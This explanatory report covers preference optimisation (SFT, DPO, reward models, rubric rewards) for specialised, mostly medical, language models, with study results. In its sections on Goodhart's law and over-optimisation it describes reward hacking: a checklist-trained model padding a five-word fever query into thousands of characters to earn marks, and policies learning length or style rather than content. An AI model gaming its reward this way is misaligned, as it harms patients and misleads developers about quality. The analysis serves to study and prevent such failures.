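# Preference Optimisation for Specialised Language Models and the Risks of Over-Optimising

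## What preference optimisation is and what can go wrong

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, or on scores that stand in for such judgements. The training makes answers like the better one more probable and answers like the worse one less probable. Developers use it to adapt general models to professional work such as medicine, law, finance and translation, where a practitioner can often say which of two answers is better but would struggle to write a general rule for what makes an answer good.

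The judgements and scores only approximate the quality the developer wants. If training goes far enough, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The evidence on it in specialised models comes mostly from medicine, and from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with today's leading systems.

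### From raw text to preferred answers

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next word or fragment of a word. It learns a broad range of language and a good deal of medicine, since the text includes medical writing, but it does not reliably answer questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

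*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical models trained on checklists, includes the message "My baby has a fever" as a test case. A model that has only been pretrained might well continue the message as a forum post, writing the parent's next three sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects that. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. For the fever message a physician might write a reply that asks the baby's age and says that a fever in the first three months of life needs medical attention at once. After enough examples of this kind the model replies in the same manner. Imitation has a weakness, though: the model sees only good answers. A harmless change of wording and a dangerous change of age limit are both departures from the example, and the training signal does little to tell them apart. (The vocabulary in medical papers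 is loose. Some authors report that they pretrained a model when they in fact updated the weights of an existing one, which is fine-tuning, as *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* points out.)

Preference optimisation usually starts from the fine-tuned model and adds rejected answers, which may be bad or only worse than the chosen ones. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats these rejected answers as the key difference from SFT. Suppose the model drafts two replies to the parent. Draft A asks for the baby's age and temperature, says that a baby under three months with 38°C or more needs emergency care now, and names a few warning signs for older babies. Draft B explains what a fever is, lists the common causes, recommends fluids and light clothing, and gives the emergency advice in its last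 paragraph. Both are accurate, but a paediatrician picks A. The parent's message and the two drafts, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, make up a preference pair.

Training on this pair shifts the model's parameters slightly, making draft A a little more probable and draft B a little less, rather than storing A as the correct reply. Because the same parameters produce every other answer, the shift also affects replies about chest pain and head injuries. One pair has almost no effect, but thousands of consistent pairs can train the model to put the urgent advice first.

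They can also build other habits, because each pair records which draft the paediatrician chose but not why. If the chosen drafts also happen to be shorter, warmer in tone or full of bullet points, the model learns those traits too.

### Policy, reward model and reference model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over answers. Given the fever message, it assigns some probability to draft A, some to draft B and a tiny amount to each of countless other replies. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

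Experts such as paediatricians cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so the older form of preference optimisation trains a second model on the preference pairs to predict which answer the experts would choose. This reward model can score any answer, including answers unlike those the experts saw. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

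The reference model is a frozen copy of the model at the start of this training stage, normally the one produced by SFT. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and climbs quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference model would almost never have given.

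Training commonly rewards high scores and penalises KL divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary drafts about fever has no sound basis for scoring a forty-paragraph reply.

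The limit is crude because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the change is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. For example, dropping the one sentence about the baby's age might add very little KL divergence.

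### What makes a domain specialised

Preference optimisation is difficult in domains where few people can judge the answers, and this is the sense of "specialised" that matters here. Technical vocabulary alone does not make a domain specialised in this sense. Cookery has plenty of it, but also has millions of competent judges.

The method was first used with much easier judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of clips lasting a second or two. The contractors typically chose between the clips in three to five seconds. Almost anyone can see which of two simulated robots is closer to doing a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained a general assistant, hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. Neither arrangement would be adequate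 for judging a discharge summary or an indemnity clause. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models, needed 262 physicians to write its 48,562 marking criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey that calls the cost of such expert work prohibitive. In *Decoding large language models for radiology*, Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) report that the amount of feedback needed from radiologists has held back reinforcement learning from human preferences in their field.

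Errors are also more dangerous in these fields, where a missed haemorrhage or a mistranslated dose can kill. The people who receive the answers often cannot check them. A parent who reads a fluent reply with the wrong age limit cannot tell that it is wrong, so they don't complain and the developer doesn't learn of the error.

These conditions make each other worse. The shortage of experts pushes developers towards substitutes, such as less qualified judges, other language models and automatic scores, in the fields where the substitutes' mistakes are hardest to see and most harmful.

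### When the measure becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In preference optimisation, the measure is the proxy score that training raises in place of the quality the developer wants.

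The fever message shows how this happens. Suppose a checklist gives a reply one mark for the right triage decision, meaning the judgement of how urgently the baby needs care, and others for reminders about fluids, light clothing and rest. Every item is sensible. But as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues, a reminder to keep drinking can earn as much as the correct triage decision and is far easier to produce. The policy can write the reminder almost entirely from what it learned in pretraining, but it may not reliably manage the clinical reasoning that triage requires. A reply can therefore miss the right triage decision and make up the marks with correct advice that nobody asked for.

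One policy in that study, trained on checklists of this kind, answered the five words with 10,890 characters. Physicians had separately written two criteria for the case. The answer should give an emergency referral that is not too wordy or indirect, and it should either ask about the missing facts or give advice covering the likely situations. The judge model (a language model that grades the answers) marked the long answer as meeting neither. An answer can fail this way even if all the added advice is true, because the extra text makes it harder for a frightened parent to find the one sentence that matters.

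In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that a long-tailed distribution, where very large gaps are rare but not negligible, favours harm. A fever reply that opens with the emergency advice and then rambles is a mild case. A reply that earns nearly every mark but omits the emergency advice has the sort of large gap their argument concerns, and a checklist that only adds up marks allows this to happen.

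### True answers and justified confidence

In specialised work, factuality and calibration deserve separate attention because a rising preference score guarantees neither. Factuality is the extent to which the claims in an answer are true. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A developer can read confidence from the probability the model assigns to its answer, or ask the model to state a percentage. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

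A model can have much better factuality than another but worse calibration. For example, if two models each answer 100 questions about infant fever, the first might get 90 right and attach 99% confidence to every answer, while the second gets 40 right and attaches 40% confidence to every answer. A nurse cannot tell which of the first model's answers to check, because its ten errors have the same confidence as its correct answers. The second model is often wrong, but its low confidence shows the nurse that its answers are unreliable. If a clinic sends every answer below 70% confidence to a doctor, it will catch all 60 of the second model's errors and none of the first model's ten.

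The model that gets 40 right is still not useful, because the doctor ends up answering every question. A clinic needs a model that is usually right and is less confident on the questions it gets wrong.

Preference pairs are weak evidence of whether a claim is true and how confident the model should be in it. A "chosen" draft was judged better than the other draft, but it may still be false. If both drafts give the same wrong age limit, a paediatrician's choice between them does not correct it. Pairs also don't indicate how confident the model should be. A judge who cannot verify a claim may favour the draft that sounds more certain, and training on many such choices would reward confidence whether or not the facts support it.

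Factuality also differs from faithfulness to the input. Vahdati and colleagues class a report as hallucination if it describes a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) when the input shows none. Their example of a factual error is a model that correctly spots a dense area in the lung but calls it consistent with pneumonia when it is more suggestive of a tumour. A check that catches one of these errors can easily miss the other.

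### From human comparisons to checklists

The method has developed largely through changes to the proxy. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate or specify it. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a policy against it. Goodhart's problem was already present, and they kept collecting comparisons during training partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

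Other researchers applied the approach to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarisation. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a general assistant. They trained the model on example answers, used ranked answers to train a reward model, and then applied reinforcement learning, a sequence that later became familiar. They acknowledged that the model mostly reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers. This is a concern for a medical model, because the preferences of a general workforce are not those of paediatricians.

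In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and keeps the reference model as an anchor. It removed the reinforcement learning loop and much of the computation. Savage and colleagues could run their clinical experiments on a single graphics processor. The review by Vahdati and colleagues lists DPO as not prone to reward model bias, but this is true only in the narrow sense that DPO has no separate reward model to be biased. The preference pairs are still a proxy, and they contain any bias the judges had.

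Reinforcement learning had its greatest success in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Most medical questions can't be checked this way. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed having a judge model score each answer against a checklist written for that prompt. One of their reasons was that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. They paired these rubric rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

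A developer can read a checklist and see what earns marks. But Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric rewards are still proxies, because training pushes the policy to pass the checklist as the judge model applies it, whether or not the answer serves the person who asked.

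## Deciding whether a specialised model needs preference tuning

Whether a developer should stop after SFT on example answers or go on to train on preference pairs depends largely on the task. SFT is probably enough for sorting text by a rule that someone can write down. Preference tuning has helped most on tasks that need judgement, such as deciding who should reply to a patient's message, and on tasks where the model already does well and its remaining mistakes are subtle. It has done little for models that lacked the necessary knowledge. These findings all come from small models.

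### Five clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each task, they fine-tuned the model on example answers, chose the version that did best on a development set, and trained it further with DPO. They then scored the original, fine-tuned and DPO-trained models on held-out cases. The training sets had 300 to 4,500 examples, about as many as a single hospital could realistically assemble.

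In the simplest task, the model decided whether a passage described a urinary tract infection, a diagnosis that required both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. In the clinical reasoning task, it answered licensing-exam questions on diagnosis and treatment without the multiple-choice options. Another task was to summarise hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences. The last two tasks used real messages from patients at Stanford clinics. In one, the model decided whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply, and in the other, whether the message was urgent.

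In each cell below, the first figure is for Llama and the second for Mistral. The F1 score combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and measure | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection or not (F1) | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 7% / 22% | 28% / 33% | 36% / 40% |
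| Discharge summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 3.93 | 4.21 / 3.98 | 4.34 / 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| Urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

(For Mistral's SFT score on who should reply, the paper's abstract gives 0.52 and its results section 0.58.)

DPO improved on SFT for both models in clinical reasoning, summaries and choosing who should reply, and all six gains were statistically significant. It did not help with urinary infections, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. On urgency, Llama rose from 0.79 to 0.91, while Mistral, which had started higher, fell from 0.87 to 0.85, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Both models had the same messages and labels, so the type of task alone does not determine whether a model needs preference tuning.

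Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to associate key words with answers, which is enough for a rule like "white cells plus symptoms", while direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches subtler patterns by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. They did not test this explanation, and it fits their triage data badly. The triage task has only two possible labels, so the rejected label adds no information to the correct one. DPO's gain on this task must come from how it uses the labels or from the additional training. Additional training is the less likely explanation, because they chose the length of each SFT run by finding where validation error levelled off, but they did not rule it out by giving a second model the same amount of further SFT.

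The clinical reasoning result is the most convincing of the five, because at least two physicians graded every answer and they agreed 97.2% of the time. However, the rejected answers were wrong exam options picked at random, which is a crude substitute for an expert's choice between two plausible diagnoses. The summaries are weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and the older Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, so GPT-4 then graded models that had been trained towards its own way of summarising. It is also unclear whether a physician would notice a gain of 0.1 on a five-point scale.

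DPO needed two to four times the computing time of SFT. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took about 160 minutes, against 50 for SFT.

### The same material without the pairs

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with a matched SFT baseline on models that answer questions about medical images. They used LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and sampled 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. They used these samples to train one SFT model and nine DPO variants. Some variants contrasted a true answer with a false one, others contrasted an intact image with a noisy one, and some did both.

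All nine DPO variants raised accuracy on questions about radiology and pathology images, but so did SFT. On LLaVA-Med, SFT raised accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, and the DPO variants scored between 39.0% and 42.0%. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT raised it from 49.1% to 51.9%, and the variants scored between 49.6% and 53.2%. Only seven of the eighteen DPO runs beat the corresponding SFT model, none by more than 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit of DPO may come largely from additional training.

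A study without an SFT baseline cannot rule out that SFT alone would have produced similar gains. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, used DPO to teach Mistral 7B to rewrite intensive-care nursing notes in a clear, standard form. Word overlap with the reference notes (BLEU) rose from 0.173 to 0.318, and experts' accuracy ratings rose by 14.4 points. These large gains were measured against the untuned model. SFT on the chosen answers might have achieved much of the same improvement, because they were expert-checked rewrites that a model can learn to imitate.

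Results were worse for report writing. Kim and colleagues measured completeness, the share of statements in a reference report that the model's report supports. On chest X-rays, SFT cut LLaVA-Med's completeness from 15.8% to 11.0%. Seven of the nine DPO variants also reduced it, by up to five points, and two increased it. HuatuoGPT-Vision's completeness changed by less than one point in either direction. The variant that improved LLaVA-Med's image captions the most, by 3.1 points, made its X-ray reports 4.8 points less complete, which a developer who tested only captions would have missed.

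Two experts also examined 40 captions from each of several versions of LLaVA-Med and rated the severity of errors in how each caption described the image. A severe error could compromise a diagnosis, while a minor one left the clinical meaning largely intact. The untuned model made severe errors in 33 captions and minor ones in 3. After DPO with false answers written by GPT-4o, 20 captions had severe errors and 12 had minor ones, and the number with none rose from 4 to 8.

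Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift from severe to minor errors that leaves the underlying problem unsolved. That is fair, since half the DPO captions still misread the image badly. But replacing severe errors with minor ones has some value in a clinic, and SFT did not achieve this. Of its 40 captions, 34 had severe errors and 6 had minor ones. Forty captions is a small sample, but DPO had an advantage here that the accuracy scores hardly showed.

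The best result came from pairs aimed at errors the experts had already seen. The model often mistook the kind of image, confused left with right, named the wrong body part or named the right one too vaguely. Kim and colleagues built pairs in which the rejected answer differed from the preferred one only by one such error, such as "left" instead of "right". Accuracy on the image questions rose to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier variant. On questions that depended on recognising the kind of image, it rose from 49.8% for the untuned model to 69.4%.

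This is promising, but the comparison includes no SFT model trained on the chosen answers from the new pairs, so part of the gain may come from better-selected examples. The score also covers short questions about images, whereas the problems with LLaVA-Med arose in report writing.

### Preference pairs add little knowledge

Preference tuning can correct confusion between left and right if the model can learn to distinguish them. It helps less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *MedLLM* with a medical model of only 0.1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on exam questions, then ran DPO on pairs that set the correct answer against each incorrect one. DPO widened the average margin, the difference between the log probabilities of the correct answer and an incorrect one, from 0.10 to 0.54. A typical correct answer went from about 1.1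 times as likely as a wrong one to about 1.7 times, but average accuracy on four medical tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. If that is already the correct option, widening the margin doesn't affect accuracy. If the model gives a wrong option a 40% probability and the correct one 30%, training might move them to 36% and 34%, but the answer would still be wrong. Rahman and colleagues infer that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and supplied little new knowledge. On MedQA, a test built from long case descriptions, the tuned model scored 28.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

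A model this small has little capacity to store medical facts, so the result may not hold for a model of 8 billion parameters, but the warning about the margin still applies. The margin is a proxy because DPO raises it directly, and a developer who tracked only the margin would have reported a fivefold improvement.

A 3-billion-parameter model for car repair gave a similar result. Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, trained the model to diagnose faults and tested it on 876 multiple-choice questions. SFT that included automotive tasks reached 38.2% on its own and 44.4% after continued pretraining on automotive text. DPO then added 0.9 points, or eight questions, which could easily be chance. DPO took 144 GPU-hours, compared with 47 for SFT.

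The automotive model's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, and its developers plan to repeat the step with automotive pairs. The general pairs may well have made the model's explanations clearer, which a multiple-choice test also can't measure. Still, comparisons of general chat answers seem unlikely to teach a model to find a worn valve seal. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model for statistics, fits the pattern. After DPO, the model's best version did slightly better on statistics exam questions and also improved in general reasoning.

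### Translation and near misses

The strongest case for preference tuning outside medicine comes from translation, where the quality of human references limits what a model can learn by imitation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human reference translations with the output of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For translation into English, one automatic scorer rated ALMA's version above the human one 73% of the time. A model that imitates such references also learns their omissions. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes that SFT usually trains the model towards a single reference, while comparisons between alternatives provide information about small differences in quality.

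Xu and colleagues gathered three translations of each sentence, from a human, ALMA and GPT-4. Two automatic scorers picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected, though even the worst was often good. SFT on the chosen translations barely moved ALMA. On one scorer, its average for translation out of English went from 82.7 to 82.4, and standard DPO took it to 82.1. Their own method, contrastive preference optimisation, reached 85.7. It drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term that keeps the chosen translation probable. A developer who had tried only standard DPO would have concluded that preferences were useless for this task. (*InPars+* (2025) later took up the method for generating synthetic data for search systems.)

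The same scorers selected the training pairs and graded the result, so the measured gain could be inflated. Xu and colleagues retrained the model with one scorer at a time and found similar gains on the others. They also had four bilingual raters score English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The raters scored the tuned model's version higher in 37.5% of cases and lower in 22.2%, with the rest tied. The gain looks real but moderate, and people checked it in only one of the ten translation directions.

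In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones with words randomly deleted and swapped. The score for translation out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1, so the model evidently learned more from near misses than from obvious errors. If that holds in medicine, Savage and colleagues may have underestimated DPO in their clinical study by using random wrong answers as the rejected ones. This is a guess based on translation results, but it would take little effort to test.

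Preferences can also help when nobody can write the ideal answer. Gasser, Oyarzún and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a protein design model in *Tuning ProteinMPNN to reduce protein visibility via MHC Class I*, using software that predicts which of two designs the immune system is less likely to detect.

### Moving to a domain without preferences

A developer may have preference data for one kind of text but need a model for another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, comparing SFT with five preference objectives (DPO, GRPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO). In the harder of two tests, the preference data covered informal summaries of Reddit posts, and the model then had to summarise news articles. A judge model compared each summary with one written by a person. The win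 rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's summary.

With Llama, DPO on the Reddit data won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but its win rate was 31.8 points lower on news. GRPO won only 62.6% on Reddit posts and dropped just 3.8 points on news. Karouzos and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that GRPO generalises better. For someone who needs news summaries, the final win rate matters more, and the two methods were almost equal at about 58% and 59%. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, without any preference data, reached 57%. A modest supply of good examples from the new domain may therefore help as much as a large set of preferences from the old one.

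In the other test, models tuned on engineering preferences answered cooking questions, and the choice of objective mattered much less. The judge may have been too lenient, though. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model described dripping fat, smoke and the risk of fire, and the judge counted this as helpful. Specialists may care about the difference between an engineer's outlook and a cook's, which the judge ignored.

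The largest gains on news came from pseudo-labelling, in which a bigger model writes the training answers for the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher, marking its summaries as chosen and the human-written ones as rejected. SFT on the teacher's summaries won 83.4% of comparisons on news, the best result for any method, while DPO on the pairs won 78.5%, so training on good examples was again enough without preference tuning. A tenth of the data gave about the same results.

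These win rates overstate how well the method works. The preference pairs ranked the teacher's summaries above human ones, so training taught the models to write like the teacher. Another language model then compared their summaries with human ones, and no large group of human readers checked the results.

The tuned models also became repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how far they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means no difference. SFT on mixed data scored 0.30, while the pseudo-labelled models scored 0.06 to 0.07, so their summaries were nearly identical in meaning. They recommend pseudo-labelling for high-stakes, constrained tasks, where they value reliability over variety. This advice needs qualifying for medicine, as they partly acknowledge, because the student model inherits the teacher's mistakes. All 16 summaries can contain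 the same wrong dose, and their agreement makes the dose look more trustworthy.

### Order and budget

Where both stages are worthwhile, SFT should come first. *LegalDrill* (2026), a method for training small models in legal reasoning, begins with SFT on a teacher's preferred answers to give DPO a stable start. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on news and then trained with DPO on Reddit preferences won 56.8% of comparisons on news. Adding SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO raised this to 65.6%.

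The exact division of the budget matters less. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, divided budgets of up to 15,000 examples between SFT and either DPO or GRPO for mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and general helpfulness. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits achieved at least 90% of the best achievable score. When they varied the price of SFT examples, they left out spending the whole budget on DPO because it consistently did worse than the other options.

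They also propose a cheap way to find a good split. The developer tries five splits at the full budget on the smallest model in the same family, finds the range that scores within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of that range for the larger model. In their runs, the chosen split came within 5% of the best score 94.3% of the time. Trying this on a small model is affordable because annotation costs far more than computing. They put training at no more than $0.0003 per example and human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00, and a specialist physician would presumably charge more. The experts' time is therefore a better reason to avoid DPO than its two- to fourfold computing cost.

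None of these tasks was medical, and the training data closely matched the tests. Wang and colleagues also left results with fewer than 5,000 examples out of their main analysis because they were too noisy, and every dataset in the clinical comparison is smaller than that. They cite earlier work in which SFT performed better when data were scarce. A clinic with a few hundred labelled cases should start with SFT and keep some cases back to check whether DPO improves the results.

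### Choosing by task

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text by a written rule | SFT alone | One clinical task and two models; DPO added nothing |
| Judgement that experts apply but cannot fully spell out | SFT, then DPO, checked against further SFT | Gains in most clinical tests, but not for Mistral on urgency |
| Good answers with subtle flaws, as in translation | SFT, then pairs of good and nearly good answers, with an SFT term in the objective | Automatic scores in ten directions, human ratings in one |
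| Recurring errors that experts can name | Pairs that differ only in that error | One study, on short questions about medical images |
| Missing knowledge | More domain text and domain SFT | DPO added 1.4 points in medicine and 0.9 in car repair |
| A new domain with no preferences | SFT on examples from that domain; a teacher model's answers if repetition is acceptable | Win rates from a judge model, no large human check |

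## Collecting preferences from experts and from models

How a developer builds preference pairs can matter as much as the decision to use them. In translation, Xu and colleagues benefited more from near misses than from scrambled sentences, and Kim and colleagues got their best medical-image result from pairs of answers that differed in one named error. The way the pairs are built also affects which incidental traits, such as length and tone, the model learns along with what the developer meant to teach.

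Nearly all the evidence is medical, and most of the training experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Five ways to build a pair

The most direct method is to show an expert two model answers and ask which is better. Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease asks what to take for back pain. One reply warns against ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, and lists alternatives under headings. The other recommends ibuprofen in a single line. A physician chooses the reply with the warning, and a model trained on this pair learns to favour headings and longer answers as well as the warning.

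Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, measured how much of this extra material real choices contain. They analysed 26,804 blinded choices by at least 736 clinicians between answers from 13 models. The clinicians had also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than those two scores did. Elhassan and colleagues class all three as surface features. That label fits completeness poorly, since an answer that omits a warning sign is medically worse. Still, in a substantial share of cases the clinicians chose an answer that they had scored no higher for safety.

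Developers can catch these cases by collecting scores alongside choices. When ranking models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a choice if the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. The same rule could correct training pairs, or at least flag them for review. Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) has used clinicians' preferences to train a medical model and reports improvements in 11 areas, including safety and clarity.

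Experts can also correct a draft, so that the corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. If a model's draft reply tells a patient with high potassium to repeat the blood test in three months, and the clinician changes this to "this week", the pair differs only in the detail that matters. Clinicians may also change greetings and sentences that were already fine, so the model learns their personal style. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a 2026 study of drafted replies to patients, tested DPO among other methods and found substantial uncertainty in matching the drafts to individual clinicians.

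Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, reversed the roles by having language models rewrite doctors' replies, then marking the soothing rewrites as chosen and the originals as rejected. In their example, a patient asks why an old eardrum injury still hurts. The doctor answers briefly that an eardrum heals like cut skin, while the model's reply is several times longer, offers reassurance and suggests an examination. The two answers in a pair therefore differed in author, tone and length.

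After DPO on these pairs, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 for emotional support, compared with 0.64 after SFT on the rewrites and 0.54 before tuning. Its word overlap with the doctors' replies (BLEU-1) was 23.8, compared with 27.3 after SFT. Word overlap is a poor measure of medical knowledge, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the model lost any. But facts that appear in both replies in a pair largely cancel out in DPO, so the training does little to preserve them.

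A cheaper method starts with a correct reference answer and introduces an error into a copy of it. For a contract summary, the chosen answer might say "the supplier's liability stops at twelve months' fees" and the rejected one "the supplier's liability has no limit". The developer knows exactly what is wrong with the rejected answer. However, the edit can introduce other flaws, such as clumsy grammar or an unlikely word, and the model may learn to avoid those without learning the fact.

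Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, made such errors more realistic. They took medical terms that their model had predicted correctly but with low confidence, and replaced each with the model's second choice. They then used a database of medical relationships to filter out implausible substitutes, and found that the pairs helped less without this filter.

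A model's own mistakes are often more useful as rejected answers than invented ones. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to expand a physician's spoken notes. Given a note such as "gallbladder enlarged, gallstones, size 8.6 x 4.6", a physician can tell from the numbers that the measurement belongs to the gallbladder, but a model may attach it to the stones. The faulty report becomes the rejected answer, and a correct reference report becomes the chosen one.

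A judge model found 1,804 faulty reports of this kind. DPO on the resulting pairs raised the accuracy score from 4.62 to 4.82 out of 5 on 1,311 real examinations, as graded by GPT-4.1. Hao and colleagues did not test whether more SFT on the same reference reports would have raised the score as much. Training on the pairs also teaches the model the style of the reference reports, which did no obvious harm here because the hospital wanted reports in its own format.

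Finally, a judge model can rank several samples from the model being trained. A developer might generate eight discharge summaries for one patient and pair the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. If the higher-ranked summary lists a newly prescribed blood thinner and the other omits it, the pair teaches the model to include new drugs, along with any other features the judge tends to rank highly.

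Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, compared judge models with clinicians on 576 pairs of medical answers where all the clinicians had agreed. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, a precaution worth copying. Judges were weaker at finding errors in the training data for the paper's medical model, where they caught three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. A judge that misses a hallucination may well prefer the answer containing it, which is one reason to add factuality labels to pairs.

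### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Preference pairs are on-policy when the answers come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a physician, a stronger model or an old dataset. Many medical pairs mix the two, using a human-written reference as the chosen answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. This is risky because knowing who wrote an answer is always enough to tell whether it was chosen or rejected.

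The way DPO scores answers makes the problem worse. For each token (a word or part of a word), DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It adds these up over the whole answer, and training widens the gap between the chosen total and the rejected total. Any token can contribute to the gap, and in a report of a hundred tokens, "left" is only one. If every chosen report is terse, the model can widen the gap by becoming terse while still confusing left with right.

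When both answers come from the model, they share its style, and this shortcut mostly disappears. But a model that never gives the right diagnosis produces no good answer to choose. One solution is to correct only the wrong words in the model's answer, although training on very similar answers can also lower the probability of the chosen answer.

### Style learned in place of content

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems on models that interpret medical images. To see which words received the reward, the researchers trained models with DPO, with a variant called MMedPO that gives clinically important pairs more weight, and with their own method, FIRE-MPO. All three models scored the same chest X-ray reports, and the researchers recorded which model gave the most reward to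 the medical terms in each report and which gave the most to the other words.

By chance, each of the three models would come first on 33.3% of reports. On correct reports, DPO came first for medical terms on 14.0%, compared with 27.0% for MMedPO and 59.0% for FIRE-MPO. For the other words, DPO came first most often, at 36.2%. Results were similar on incorrect reports, where the model that gives the wrong medical terms the least reward comes first. DPO came first on 16.5% of them and FIRE-MPO on 58.4%.

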